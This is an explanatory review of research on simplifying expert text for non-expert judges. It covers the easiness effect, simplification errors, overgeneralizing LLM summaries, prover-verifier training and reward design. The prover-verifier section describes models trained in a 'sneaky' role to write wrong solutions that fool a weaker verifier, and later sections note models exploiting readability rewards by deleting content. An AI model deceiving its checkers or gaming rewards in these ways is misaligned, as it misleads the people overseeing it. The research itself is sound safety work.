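In two experiments, lay readers read scientific arguments that were either easy or difficult. A later article by some of the same researchers, *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021), explains that the difficult arguments contained many technical terms, which the easy versions translated into familiar words. After reading easy arguments, people agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own evaluations, and were less inclined to ask an expert. The researchers call this the easiness effect.

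The effect also appears with texts that were not written for an experiment. *When science becomes too easy* compared articles for the public with reports for specialists. Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that the 73 participants, Germans with a range of educational backgrounds, were more inclined to agree confidently with the articles for the public.

*A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) describes two possible causes. Readers may assume that a subject is simple because one account of it is simple. Or, because the text is easy to process, its content may seem familiar and therefore more likely to be true.

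The early studies reported medium to large effects. Two later ones give detailed figures, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Measure | Plain | Technical | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Written texts about climate change, 43 students** | | | |
| Agreement with the claim | 4.40 | 3.87 | 0.150 |
| Credibility of the author | 4.33 | 3.49 | 0.312 |
| Trust in own judgment | 3.95 | 3.28 | 0.149 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 4.28 | 4.63 | 0.140 |
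| **Videos about psychology studies, 179 students** | | | |
| Credibility of the study | 5.16 | 4.56 | 0.072 |
| Confidence in own ability to evaluate the study | 3.52 | 3.11 | 0.028 |
| Ability to decide without more information | 3.14 | 2.92 | 0.010 (not significant) |

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that the wording explains once other factors in the analysis are set aside. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. The values for the climate texts are higher partly because each student read both plain and technical texts, which lets researchers remove differences between students. The two studies are closer when measured in scale points. Credibility rose by 0.84 points in one and 0.60 in the other.

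Even after reading the plain versions, these students' average trust in their own judgment was below 4, the middle of the scale.

The climate experiment also shows that the effect can depend on what readers already believe. All 43 students were convinced that people cause climate change. Two of the texts they read blamed human activities, such as methane emissions, and two blamed natural causes, such as changes in the sun. Plain wording increased agreement only with the texts that blamed human activities.

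These students were right about the cause, so plain wording made them more likely to accept true claims and no more likely to accept false ones. They got better at telling the two apart, which is what matters for a judge. But their existing beliefs protected them from the false claims. People who believed the sun was responsible might become more likely to accept false claims and no more likely to accept true ones. A non-expert judge often has no relevant belief or a wrong one.

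Warnings have done little to weaken the easiness effect. Before watching the psychology videos, some students saw a four-and-a-half-minute film that explained the effect and how to counter it. The film made no detectable difference to any of the ratings. *You'd Better Ask an Expert* tested a more specific warning, that the topic was complex. This warning only partly reduced the effect.

None of these findings proves that readers became overconfident, because people who understand more have some reason to be more confident. In Guidroz and colleagues' experiment, for example, both scores and confidence rose for the medical articles. For biology and literature, confidence rose without any sign of better scores. To show that a plain version causes overconfidence, researchers would have to compare people's confidence with the accuracy of their verdicts, but the experiments on the easiness effect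 mostly recorded only opinions.

### A larger study without the effect

*Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, which found higher ratings for an author's integrity and goodwill when a text avoided jargon, also tested for the easiness effect. Its 1,192 participants reported how far they agreed with the text, how certain they were and whether they wanted to consult an expert. Avoiding jargon did not produce the harmful effects that Scharrer and colleagues had found, and it did not make the author seem less expert.

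This result probably isn't due to having too few participants. Even if the researchers had divided the readers into four groups, comparing any two would almost certainly have detected a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation). The earlier studies are more vulnerable to chance, because small experiments tend to produce significant results only when they overestimate an effect.

But sample size cannot settle the question, because Cruz and Lombrozo also tested large groups, and their readers felt less confident and more inclined to seek an expert's advice after reading jargon. This is consistent with the easiness effect, in which readers of plainer text feel more confident and less inclined to consult an expert.

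The size of the contrast may explain more. In a pilot for the climate experiment, the plain and technical versions differed in comprehensibility by 1.6 to 2.7 standard deviations, a very large difference. The two kinds of video differed by only 0.67 and had smaller effects on confidence. For the 1,192 readers, the researchers varied the level of jargon to look for a middle ground that would help readers without misleading them. Such moderate changes may not affect confidence enough to notice.

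Comparison between texts could also affect the ratings. Students who read a technical text about methane and then a plain one about forests can feel the difference and may adjust their ratings to match, while someone who reads a single text has nothing to compare it with. But comparison can't be the whole explanation, since each student in the video experiment saw only one kind of video.

Removing jargon therefore does not always make readers overconfident. The risk seems greatest when a very technical argument is made very simple, which is also when a non-expert judge most needs the plain version.

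### Insertions, deletions and substitutions

A faithful translation is a plain-language version that adds no claim to the original and keeps every claim and qualification on which the verdict depends. Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, sorted the ways of falling short into insertions, deletions and substitutions. Each kind of error could occur in a plain version of the advice about the heart drug:

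| Error | Faulty plain version | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | "The drug was safe and seemed to help men over 65." | Accepts a claim about safety that nobody made |
| Deletion | "The researchers compared twenty groups of patients." | Never learns that they singled out one group after seeing the results |
| Substitution | "The researchers compared two groups and singled out this one after seeing the results." | Thinks that luck is an unlikely explanation |

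Changing twenty comparisons to two makes the argument much weaker. If a drug does nothing and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% with twenty independent comparisons and about 10% with two.

Plain versions often have to add definitions, so not every insertion is an error. How serious a deletion is does not depend on its length. In one example from Devaraj and colleagues, a licence lets people add short passages to a list of cover texts "in the Modified Version". The simplified sentence leaves out those four words, so it seems to allow changes to the original document as well.

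A fluent rewrite can change a finding. In one medical example, the original sentence reported no difference between two groups in operating time or complications, but the model rewrote it to say there was not enough evidence to tell whether an important difference existed. A judge could reasonably accept a conclusion based on the first statement and reject the same conclusion based on the second.

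Devaraj and colleagues had three people label each pair of original and simplified sentences. In the test set of news stories that professional editors had simplified, 43% of the sentences had lost their main idea through a deletion, compared with 27% for T5, a language model trained on such pairs. These rates overstate the problem, because an editor can move information to a neighbouring sentence. In a collection of sentences from Wikipedia and its simplified edition, only 3.5% had lost their main idea this way. The models tested were much weaker than current ones, so their figures are mainly of historical interest.

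They also tested whether automatic scores detect these errors. BERTScore, a program that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning, had a correlation of −0.75 with the severity of deletions but only −0.13 with the severity of substitutions. When "two" replaces "twenty", nearly all the words stay the same, so such a program still rates the sentences as very similar. SARI, then the most popular score for simplified text, had little connection with any of the three types of error.

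Later classifications make finer distinctions. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) separates false statements that contradict the source from those that contradict general knowledge, and treats irrelevant additions as a separate error. True statements can also mislead judges of AI arguments. If an AI system's argument rested on a false premise and the model writing the plain version corrected it without noting the change, the judge would approve an argument that the AI system never made.

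Guidroz and colleagues used a more detailed scheme to improve their rewrites. One model rated how readable each rewrite was, from 1 to 10. Another split the original into separate claims, looked for each of them in the rewrite, and listed any claims that had no counterpart in the original. It then added penalty points for eight errors:

| Error | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| A whole claim is missing | 2 |
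| A claim has lost detail | 1 |
| A claim has lost nuance | 2 |
| The rewrite adds something false | 4 |
| The rewrite adds something irrelevant | 1 |
| A claim has become false | 4 |
| A claim has changed significantly | 3 |
| A claim has changed slightly | 1 |

The researchers subtracted a tenth of the total from the readability rating. A model then revised the rewriting instructions over 824 rounds, and the researchers chose from those with the best average scores.

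On this scale, each missing claim lowers the score by 0.2 points and each false addition lowers it by 0.4. Instructions that made every text one point more readable would therefore have scored higher even if each rewrite had lost four claims, for a penalty of 0.8. The researchers chose the weights based on how serious they thought each error was. A judge might need very different weights, because losing the words "after seeing the results" can be worse than losing every other detail in the passage.

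On some questions, people did worse with the rewrites than with the originals. Guidroz and colleagues could not tell whether errors in the rewrites or chance caused these drops.

### Summaries that claim too much

Plain-language versions often make a finding sound broader than it was. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles.

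They counted a text as broad if its conclusions showed at least one of three signs. The first is a statement about a whole category that doesn't indicate how many members it applies to, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second is the present tense, because "the drug reduces pain" is a broader claim than "the drug reduced pain in this trial". The third is a recommendation.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts usually contained more of them. The researchers tried a simple request for a summary, a request to work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies:

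| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models, and every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this idea. A setting that made the models' word choices less random cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

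One summary described dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The original reported that two particular weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The summary left out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period. A judge would have needed to know that period to decide whether the trial supported a year of treatment.

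This study compared language models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had already written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for specialists. The experts' summaries were not detectably broader than the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion compared with the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 20% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, that odds ratio would mean about 55% of the models' summaries did, not 97% (4.85 times 20%).

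The study does not show that that many summaries would mislead a reader. One example of a broad conclusion is that coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of irregular heartbeat, where the original used the past tense. Many readers would take the two sentences to mean the same thing. The measure also leaves out other errors, such as wrong numbers. A summary has to omit something, whereas a plain-language version can be as long as necessary. The *Journal Watch* writers were experts writing for other experts, and people writing for the public might drop more qualifications.

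The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its rates should not be applied to current systems. There is also no simple trend among the models it covers. ChatGPT-4o produced more broad conclusions than GPT-4 Turbo, but the later ChatGPT-4.5 produced only 41 in response to the simple request.

Peters and Chin-Yee think training on human feedback may be partly responsible. Raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to cautious, exact ones. If so, non-expert judges could contribute to the problem by rewarding models for leaving out qualifications the judges need.

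### How a clearer version can lead to a worse verdict

A judge who reads the technical advice about the heart drug may understand only that the drug had some effect in older men. That judge has to guess whether the evidence is good enough, but knows it is a guess. Suppose a model instead writes, "The drug works in men over 65. The researchers compared twenty groups of patients." The judge understands every word but accepts the result, without seeing that the twenty comparisons are a reason to doubt it.

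A simple calculation shows how better comprehension and lost content can combine. Imagine 100 sound arguments and 100 unsound ones. Judges who understand a complete argument always reach the right verdict, and judges who don't understand it guess. They understand 40% of the arguments in expert language and 70% in plain language. In the last column, the plain versions of 30 unsound arguments have lost the qualification that reveals the flaw, so judges who understand these versions accept them:

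| | Expert text | Complete plain version | Plain version with 30 lost qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments rejected after a guess | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Unsound arguments accepted after a guess | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Unsound arguments accepted with confidence | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Wrong verdicts out of 200 | 60 | 30 | 51 |

Judges reach fewer wrong verdicts with even the flawed plain versions than with the expert text, because they understand many more of the sound arguments. But they also accept more unsound arguments, 36 instead of 30, and in 21 of those cases they don't realize that anything is missing.

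These confident errors are harder to correct. If a reliable specialist decided every case in which judges were guessing, the expert text would require 120 referrals and lead to no wrong verdicts. The flawed plain versions would require only 60 referrals, but the 21 confident errors would remain. Where the easiness effect occurs, judges might also refer fewer of the cases they don't understand.

In this example, plain versions improve overall accuracy as long as the share of unsound arguments that lose the decisive qualification is below

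1 − *k*₁ ÷ *k*₂

where *k*₁ is the share of arguments that judges understand in expert language and *k*₂ is the share they understand in plain language. With 40% and 70%, the limit is about 43%. With the 30% and 35% estimated from Guidroz and colleagues' overall scores, it is only about 14%. Those scores measured knowledge of particular facts, not understanding of whole arguments, so the second figure is only a rough illustration. It does suggest that a small gain in comprehension can justify very few lost qualifications.

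Judges who also had the original could compare it with the plain version. But a judge who doesn't know what "post hoc" means is unlikely to notice that the plain version leaves it out.

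## Training a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify

Developers could train a model to write arguments that a weaker reader can check, instead of rewriting difficult arguments for outsiders afterwards. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model could verify. They then tested whether people could also check those solutions more easily.

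### Completeness and soundness

The model that writes the solutions is the prover, and the smaller model that judges them is the verifier. A prover is checkable if two conditions hold. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those from a prover trying to fool it. Let π(x) be the prover's solution to problem x, and let v(x, z) be 1 if the verifier accepts solution z and 0 if it rejects it:

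- Completeness: for every x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every x and every other prover π′ of the same kind, if π′(x) is wrong, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) notes that logicians use "sound" and "complete" differently. In logic, a system is sound if everything it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true.

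A checker can have one property without the other. Suppose that two checkers each read 100 correct solutions and 100 wrong ones that a prover wrote to fool them:

| The checker accepts | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Complete? | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that looks like careful mathematics | 100 | 100 | Yes | No |
| Only what it could have solved alone | 30 | 0 | No | Yes |

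The first checker resembles a judge who is impressed by any technical language, and it can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The second resembles a judge who distrusts everything unfamiliar. It never makes a serious mistake, but the prover's explanations don't help it.

No real model meets either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for verifiers that accepted most correct solutions and few wrong ones. Soundness is still harder to achieve than accuracy on ordinary mistakes, because a hostile prover can search for errors that the verifier misses.

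### The training loop

The method adapts a game from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), which proves that the order of play matters. If the prover moves first, the game can settle on useless strategies. A verifier that commits to its strategy first must withstand the most convincing wrong solution the prover could write in response.

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in pretraining. The problems had known answers, and the two models trained on separate halves of them. Each round had three steps:

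1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using a balanced mixture of solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earned rewards for solutions that were correct and convincing to the verifier. In the sneaky role it earned them for solutions that were wrong and convincing.
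3. The round ended when the sneaky role's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful role's correct ones. The new solutions then joined the verifier's training examples, so the same trick was less likely to work again.

Both models restarted from their original state in every round, and only the verifier's examples changed.

The reward compares several solutions to the same problem. If the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1, the average is 1, and the prover would earn the following:

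| Solution | Score minus average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, the helpful prover's solution is correct but the verifier finds it unconvincing, so the prover gets no more reward than it would for a wrong solution. This pushes the prover to write solutions that convince the verifier.

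The researchers also tried a reward that prioritized giving the right kind of answer for the role over being convincing, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell which role had written a solution without checking the mathematics. Similarly, a human judge who noticed that honest debaters tend to write plainly could start judging by style instead of checking the argument.

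### How the writing changed

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows several solutions to one problem, in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is therefore 45.

Before the training, the prover wrote that Shawna's age was 3² = 9. The answer is right, but the reader has to work out why the prover squared 3. Squaring works only because Aliya's age and the multiplier are both 3. By the fifth round, the prover stated that Shawna was three times as old as Aliya, then multiplied 3 by 3. The later version is longer and more repetitive, but it gives a reason for each calculation.

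The sneaky solutions also changed. In the first round, one claimed that 5 × 9 = 36, which most readers would catch. In the third round, another multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, making Shawna 15 and the father 75. Its calculations are all correct, so a reader can find the error only by comparing the solution with the problem. A technical argument could contain a similar error, such as a misapplied definition, and a reader who did not know the term would have no correct definition to compare it with.

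### What people could check

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. They also grew longer, whereas the length penalty in Clark and colleagues' experiment made a model's sentences shorter. Training that doesn't account for the reader can therefore make text harder to follow, whether the text gets longer or shorter. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) raises a similar concern about models that learn to reason mainly from rewards for correct outcomes.

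In the main human experiment, 75 people had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four people who did no better than chance. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness as on less heavily optimized ones.

Over successive rounds of checkability training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they could check these solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had trained on derivations written by people. The training therefore preserved the original model's readability while the prover became better at mathematics, but did not improve on it.

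The wrong solutions in this experiment came only from provers meant to give correct ones, so it measured how well people could spot honest mistakes, not deliberate deception. The evidence on sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten people had a minute for each solution. Their accuracy fell over the rounds, but they judged the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline, while learning could have made it look smaller.

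The pilot is therefore much weaker evidence than the main experiment. If the decline was real, the method produces both a model that is easier to check and one that is better at misleading people. The researchers suggest using the sneaky model's output to train AI critics.

The size of the verifier also mattered. A verifier as large as the prover did not work well, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted every attack the researchers tried after the first round, while those with a thousandth remained vulnerable for longer. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father opened with sentences such as "Let us introduce some useful notations" and concluded that the answer was 385 dollars. This is only one sample, but it suggests that a checker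 too weak to follow the mathematics can reward solutions for looking mathematical, much as Cruz and Lombrozo's readers preferred circular explanations that contained jargon.

### The legibility tax

OpenAI reports that checkability training raised accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% with checkability training and 80% without it. Together, these figures imply that the original model solved roughly 40% of the problems. The 20-point gap is the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses by having to write solutions that a weaker reader can check.

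Kirchner and colleagues think part of the loss in accuracy arose because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to the checker. A language model reasons as it writes, so constraining its writing also constrains its reasoning. A person solving a problem aloud in words a ten-year-old could follow might also make more mistakes than someone with scratch paper. Using one network for both prover roles may have lowered accuracy further, as the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round.

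The researchers proposed separating the two jobs, and Kim and Lee tried it. They first trained a solver to get the right answer. They then trained a second model, the translator, to turn the solver's work into a form that a small verifier could check while keeping the solver's answer. On a test of 1,024 school mathematics problems, the results were:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
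| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover with checkability training | 22.3% |

The translator kept nearly all of the solver's accuracy. But the last row probably exaggerates the tax, because Kim and Lee used much weaker models than OpenAI did and, as they acknowledge, their single prover couldn't reason before writing its proof.

It is less clear that the translations were easier to check, because Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They counted a translation as faithful if it gave the same final answer as the solver, and 99.8% did, but this measure does not cover the reasoning before the answer. In one problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the solver has to find the total. After eight rounds of training, the translator wrote that 3 × 42 = 126 and then gave 168 as the answer. The solver had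 added 42 to 126, but the translator left that step out. The sneaky version did the same multiplication and gave 126 as the answer. A hurried reader might well prefer the wrong solution, because its answer matches its last calculation.

### Weak readers who know the words

It is uncertain whether this training would reduce jargon. The school problems were about ages, books and lemonade, so people who checked the solutions needed arithmetic and attention but no new vocabulary. Training also depended on known answers to teach the verifier and reward the prover, whereas non-expert judges are most useful when nobody knows the answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on questions with known answers would also write checkable solutions to questions without them, but they did not test this.

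Checkability training penalizes whatever the verifier handles poorly, which may not be what confuses a person. A small model can be bad at reasoning and still have a large vocabulary. It has probably seen "multiplicity" and "post hoc" many times in its training texts. If it accepts an argument that uses these terms without defining them, training does not push the prover to add definitions, even though a non-expert would not be able to follow the argument.

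*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the weaker model can affect the way a stronger model learns to write. West and colleagues had the two models take turns writing each solution, switching at random between words, and trained the stronger model only on solutions that reached the correct answer. At first, 99% of the stronger model's answers repeated each calculation inside double angle brackets, a notation that West and colleagues call jargon and that the weaker model did not use. After 20 training updates, none of its answers did.

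When the weaker model wrote in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the stronger one switched to that language. It adapted to its partner, so training with a partner that used technical terms fluently would do little to discourage them. Some of the sneaky solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' third round still contained the same double brackets, which a verifier trained on similar texts would already have encountered.

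The stronger model's accuracy fell from 39% to 33% in those 20 updates, while the weaker model's accuracy was 24%. The drop may not be a legibility tax, since accuracy fell by a similar amount when the stronger model trained on its own solutions. The notation remained in 99% of its answers in that case, so the weaker model's participation removed it in the other run.

That does not show the stronger model learned what its partner could understand. It may have partly copied the partner's style, because its training also rewarded it for reproducing the partner's words. However, the notation still disappeared when the researchers gave those words less weight. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a pair can succeed because one model corrects the other's errors or solves most of the problem, even if the weaker one does not follow the reasoning.

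*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a reward aimed more directly at missing steps. The reward is higher when a teacher model's explanation raises the probability that a student model assigns to the known solution, and when each part of the explanation is something the student could plausibly have written next. The second condition discourages sudden leaps in reasoning. But plausibility depends partly on the student's vocabulary, so the reward would not discourage jargon within that vocabulary.

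In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could reach the right answer from there. They tested 12 strong models and about 84,000 pieces of reasoning. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help weak models less, but the correlation was only −0.39. The most accurate model ranked 11th for helpfulness, while the third and fourth most accurate ranked first and third.

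The researchers then asked weak models to judge whether solutions were correct. In mathematics, the weak models' rejections were more often right when the solution came from a model whose reasoning was easy to continue (a correlation of 0.90 in one test). For graduate-level science questions, no such link remained once the researchers accounted for length. They suggest that a weak model can recheck a calculation but cannot derive a scientific fact it does not know. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), the verifier's verdicts similarly fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard specialist questions.

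A non-expert reading about a drug trial is closer to the science case than to the mathematics one, because even a clear account of every step would leave the reader dependent on facts from elsewhere. But neither study tested people, and neither separated the effect of missing facts from that of unfamiliar terms.

### Proofs that nobody has to follow

People can now check a mathematical proof without understanding it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, usually so that a computer can check it. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs.

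On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, as 17 million lines of Lean code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge made it with the AI model Claude and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.)

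A Lean proof checker follows fixed rules, so neither jargon nor a confident tone can help a wrong proof. Two of the checkers that the communities used come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. This brings them much closer to perfect soundness than any verifier that learns from examples. The drawback is that the prover has to write out every step, though no person has to read them.

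People who rely on the result still have to trust the verification process. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a Lean-verified claim without studying it is "basically an appeal to authority". Such trust has a better basis than trust in an expert witness, because dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and several independent programs checked the proof.

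Readers must also know what the proof proves, because Lean confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, not that the statement means what a reader thinks it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, therefore sets out tests for AI-written code. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's finding that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. In one of these papers, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not said that the code proved the conjecture, but an outsider who heard that the paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

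Jargon in the statement can therefore still mislead people, even if they never look at the proof. In the case of the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. A non-expert could not have done the vetting, and even familiar symbols can have special meanings. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 is 0 for the counting numbers, because they include no negative numbers. A theorem that contains a minus sign may mean something different from what it appears to mean.

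Most of the arguments that non-experts judge also depend on facts that a proof can't establish. Lean could check a calculation of how likely twenty comparisons are to produce a false alarm, but not whether the investigators in the heart-drug trial chose their subgroup after seeing the results.

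## Can models be trained to translate expert text faithfully?

Developers can easily reward a model for writing simply, because a program can count long sentences and technical terms. Rewarding a model for keeping the original's meaning is much harder. A judge who needs a plain version will also have trouble noticing when the meaning has changed.

### What a faithful version has to keep

A faithful translation adds no claims, but what it may leave out depends on the question the judge has to answer.

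Suppose a trial compares a new antibiotic with an old one and finds the new drug "non-inferior within a three-point margin", and a model translates this as "works just as well".

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new treatment can be and still be acceptable. This margin is three percentage points here. If the old drug cures 85% of patients and the new one 83.5%, with about 7,000 patients taking each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to −0.3 points. The whole interval lies above −3, so the new drug is non-inferior and the original statement is true. But the interval also excludes zero, which is good evidence that the new drug cures fewer people, so the translation is false.

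Whether this matters depends on the question:

| Question for the judge | Answer from the original | Answer from "works just as well" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trial show that the new drug is better? | No | No |
| Is it a reasonable choice for someone allergic to the old drug? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the trial show that it cures as many people? | No | Yes |
| Should a patient take it to avoid mild nausea? | Only if that is worth up to three fewer chances in 100 of a cure | Yes |
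| Can a health service switch 100,000 patients without losing any cures? | Perhaps not, since it could lose up to 3,000 | Yes |

The change alters only the last three of the five answers. A model can therefore simplify text more safely when it is given the question.

The error can also accumulate. If a third drug is non-inferior to the second by the same margin, and a fourth to the third, the fourth could be almost nine points worse than the first. A reader of the plain versions would think all four worked equally well.

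A faithful version might read:

> The researchers decided in advance to accept the new drug if it cured at most three fewer people in every 100 than the old one. It met that standard, but it may still cure slightly fewer people.

The faithful translation takes 38 words, while the unfaithful one takes four. The model also needs the rest of the trial report to write the faithful one, because "point" could otherwise mean a point on a pain scale.

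### A reward with two parts

An obvious way to train a translator is to give each plain version a score *S* for simplicity and a score *F* for fidelity to the original, both from 0 to 1, and combine them:

*R* = *w* × *S* + (1 − *w*) × *F*

Here *w* is the weight on simplicity. Suppose a summary with the faithful sentence scores 0.70 for simplicity and 0.98 for fidelity. Replacing that sentence with "works just as well" raises simplicity to 0.90 and lowers fidelity only to 0.96, because the rest of the summary is unchanged. With equal weights, the faithful summary scores 0.84 and the unfaithful one 0.93. The faithful summary scores higher only if fidelity has more than ten times the weight of simplicity.

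Reducing the weight on simplicity doesn't solve the problem if the fidelity measure gives both summaries the same score, because even a small weight then gives the simpler one a higher total score. Training makes such flaws more serious, because a model that tries many versions tends to find the changes the measure misses.

*RLDE* is a real example of such a reward. *RLDE* (2026) describes a system that edits a document in several passes and earns rewards for readability, predictable wording and grammar. It loses points if an edit changes the meaning too much:

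penalty = max(0, τ − similarity)

The similarity score compares numerical representations of the text before and after the edit, and τ is a threshold. The formula doesn't penalize an edit that scores above the threshold, so changing "twenty" to "two" could go unpenalized. It also compares each draft with the previous draft instead of the original, which lets small changes add up. A second penalty, for shortening the text, works the same way. If its threshold were 80%, four edits could each remove a fifth of the text without penalty and leave only 41% of it. The researchers mention deleting text as a way for a model to exploit a readability reward.

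Other rewards encourage a model to write too much. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) uses SARI, which compares the words a model keeps, adds and deletes with a person's simplification. Extra text gave the model more chances to match the person's words, so the researchers added a length penalty. A model trained this way may also learn to repeat the person's omissions. Devaraj and colleagues found that professional editors often remove a sentence's main idea.

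The simplicity score has the usual weaknesses of readability formulas. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs, using the same two counts as Flesch's reading-ease score. Splitting a 30-word sentence in half therefore lowers the grade by 5.85 without replacing any difficult words. *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (2026) applies the formula to Guardian articles that people had rewritten for learners of English. The elementary versions scored about 2.9 grades lower than the advanced ones, and shorter sentences accounted for 71% of the difference. It cites evidence that such formulas are moderate to poor predictors of how much this kind of rewriting helps readers.

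### Models trained to write simply

Developers have usually taught models to simplify scientific abstracts by showing them originals paired with plain versions. Reinforcement learning needs only texts or questions and a way to score the model's attempts.

In *REPQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to answer patients' health questions. The reward was highest for answers at a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 6 that contained no medical terms. It penalized trivial answers but included no measure of fidelity. The most effective method also directed more of the reward signal at the medical terms. Across the three models, this method lowered the grade level by 41% and the share of medical terms by 73% on average.

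To test whether the answers still contained the right information, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini read each answer and use it to choose an option in a multiple-choice question. Averaged over all 533 questions, the results for two of the models were:

| Model | Grade level | Medical terms | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 9.1 | 4.3% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, told to write simply | 4.4 | 3.1% | 74% |
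| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 5.4 | 1.0% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to write simply | 6.0 | 3.5% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 5.8 | 1.9% | 71% |

Readability training lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by about five points, while telling it to write plainly lowered it by about ten. For Llama, training lowered accuracy more than the instruction did. Readability training therefore doesn't always lose more information than prompting, though both can lose a lot.

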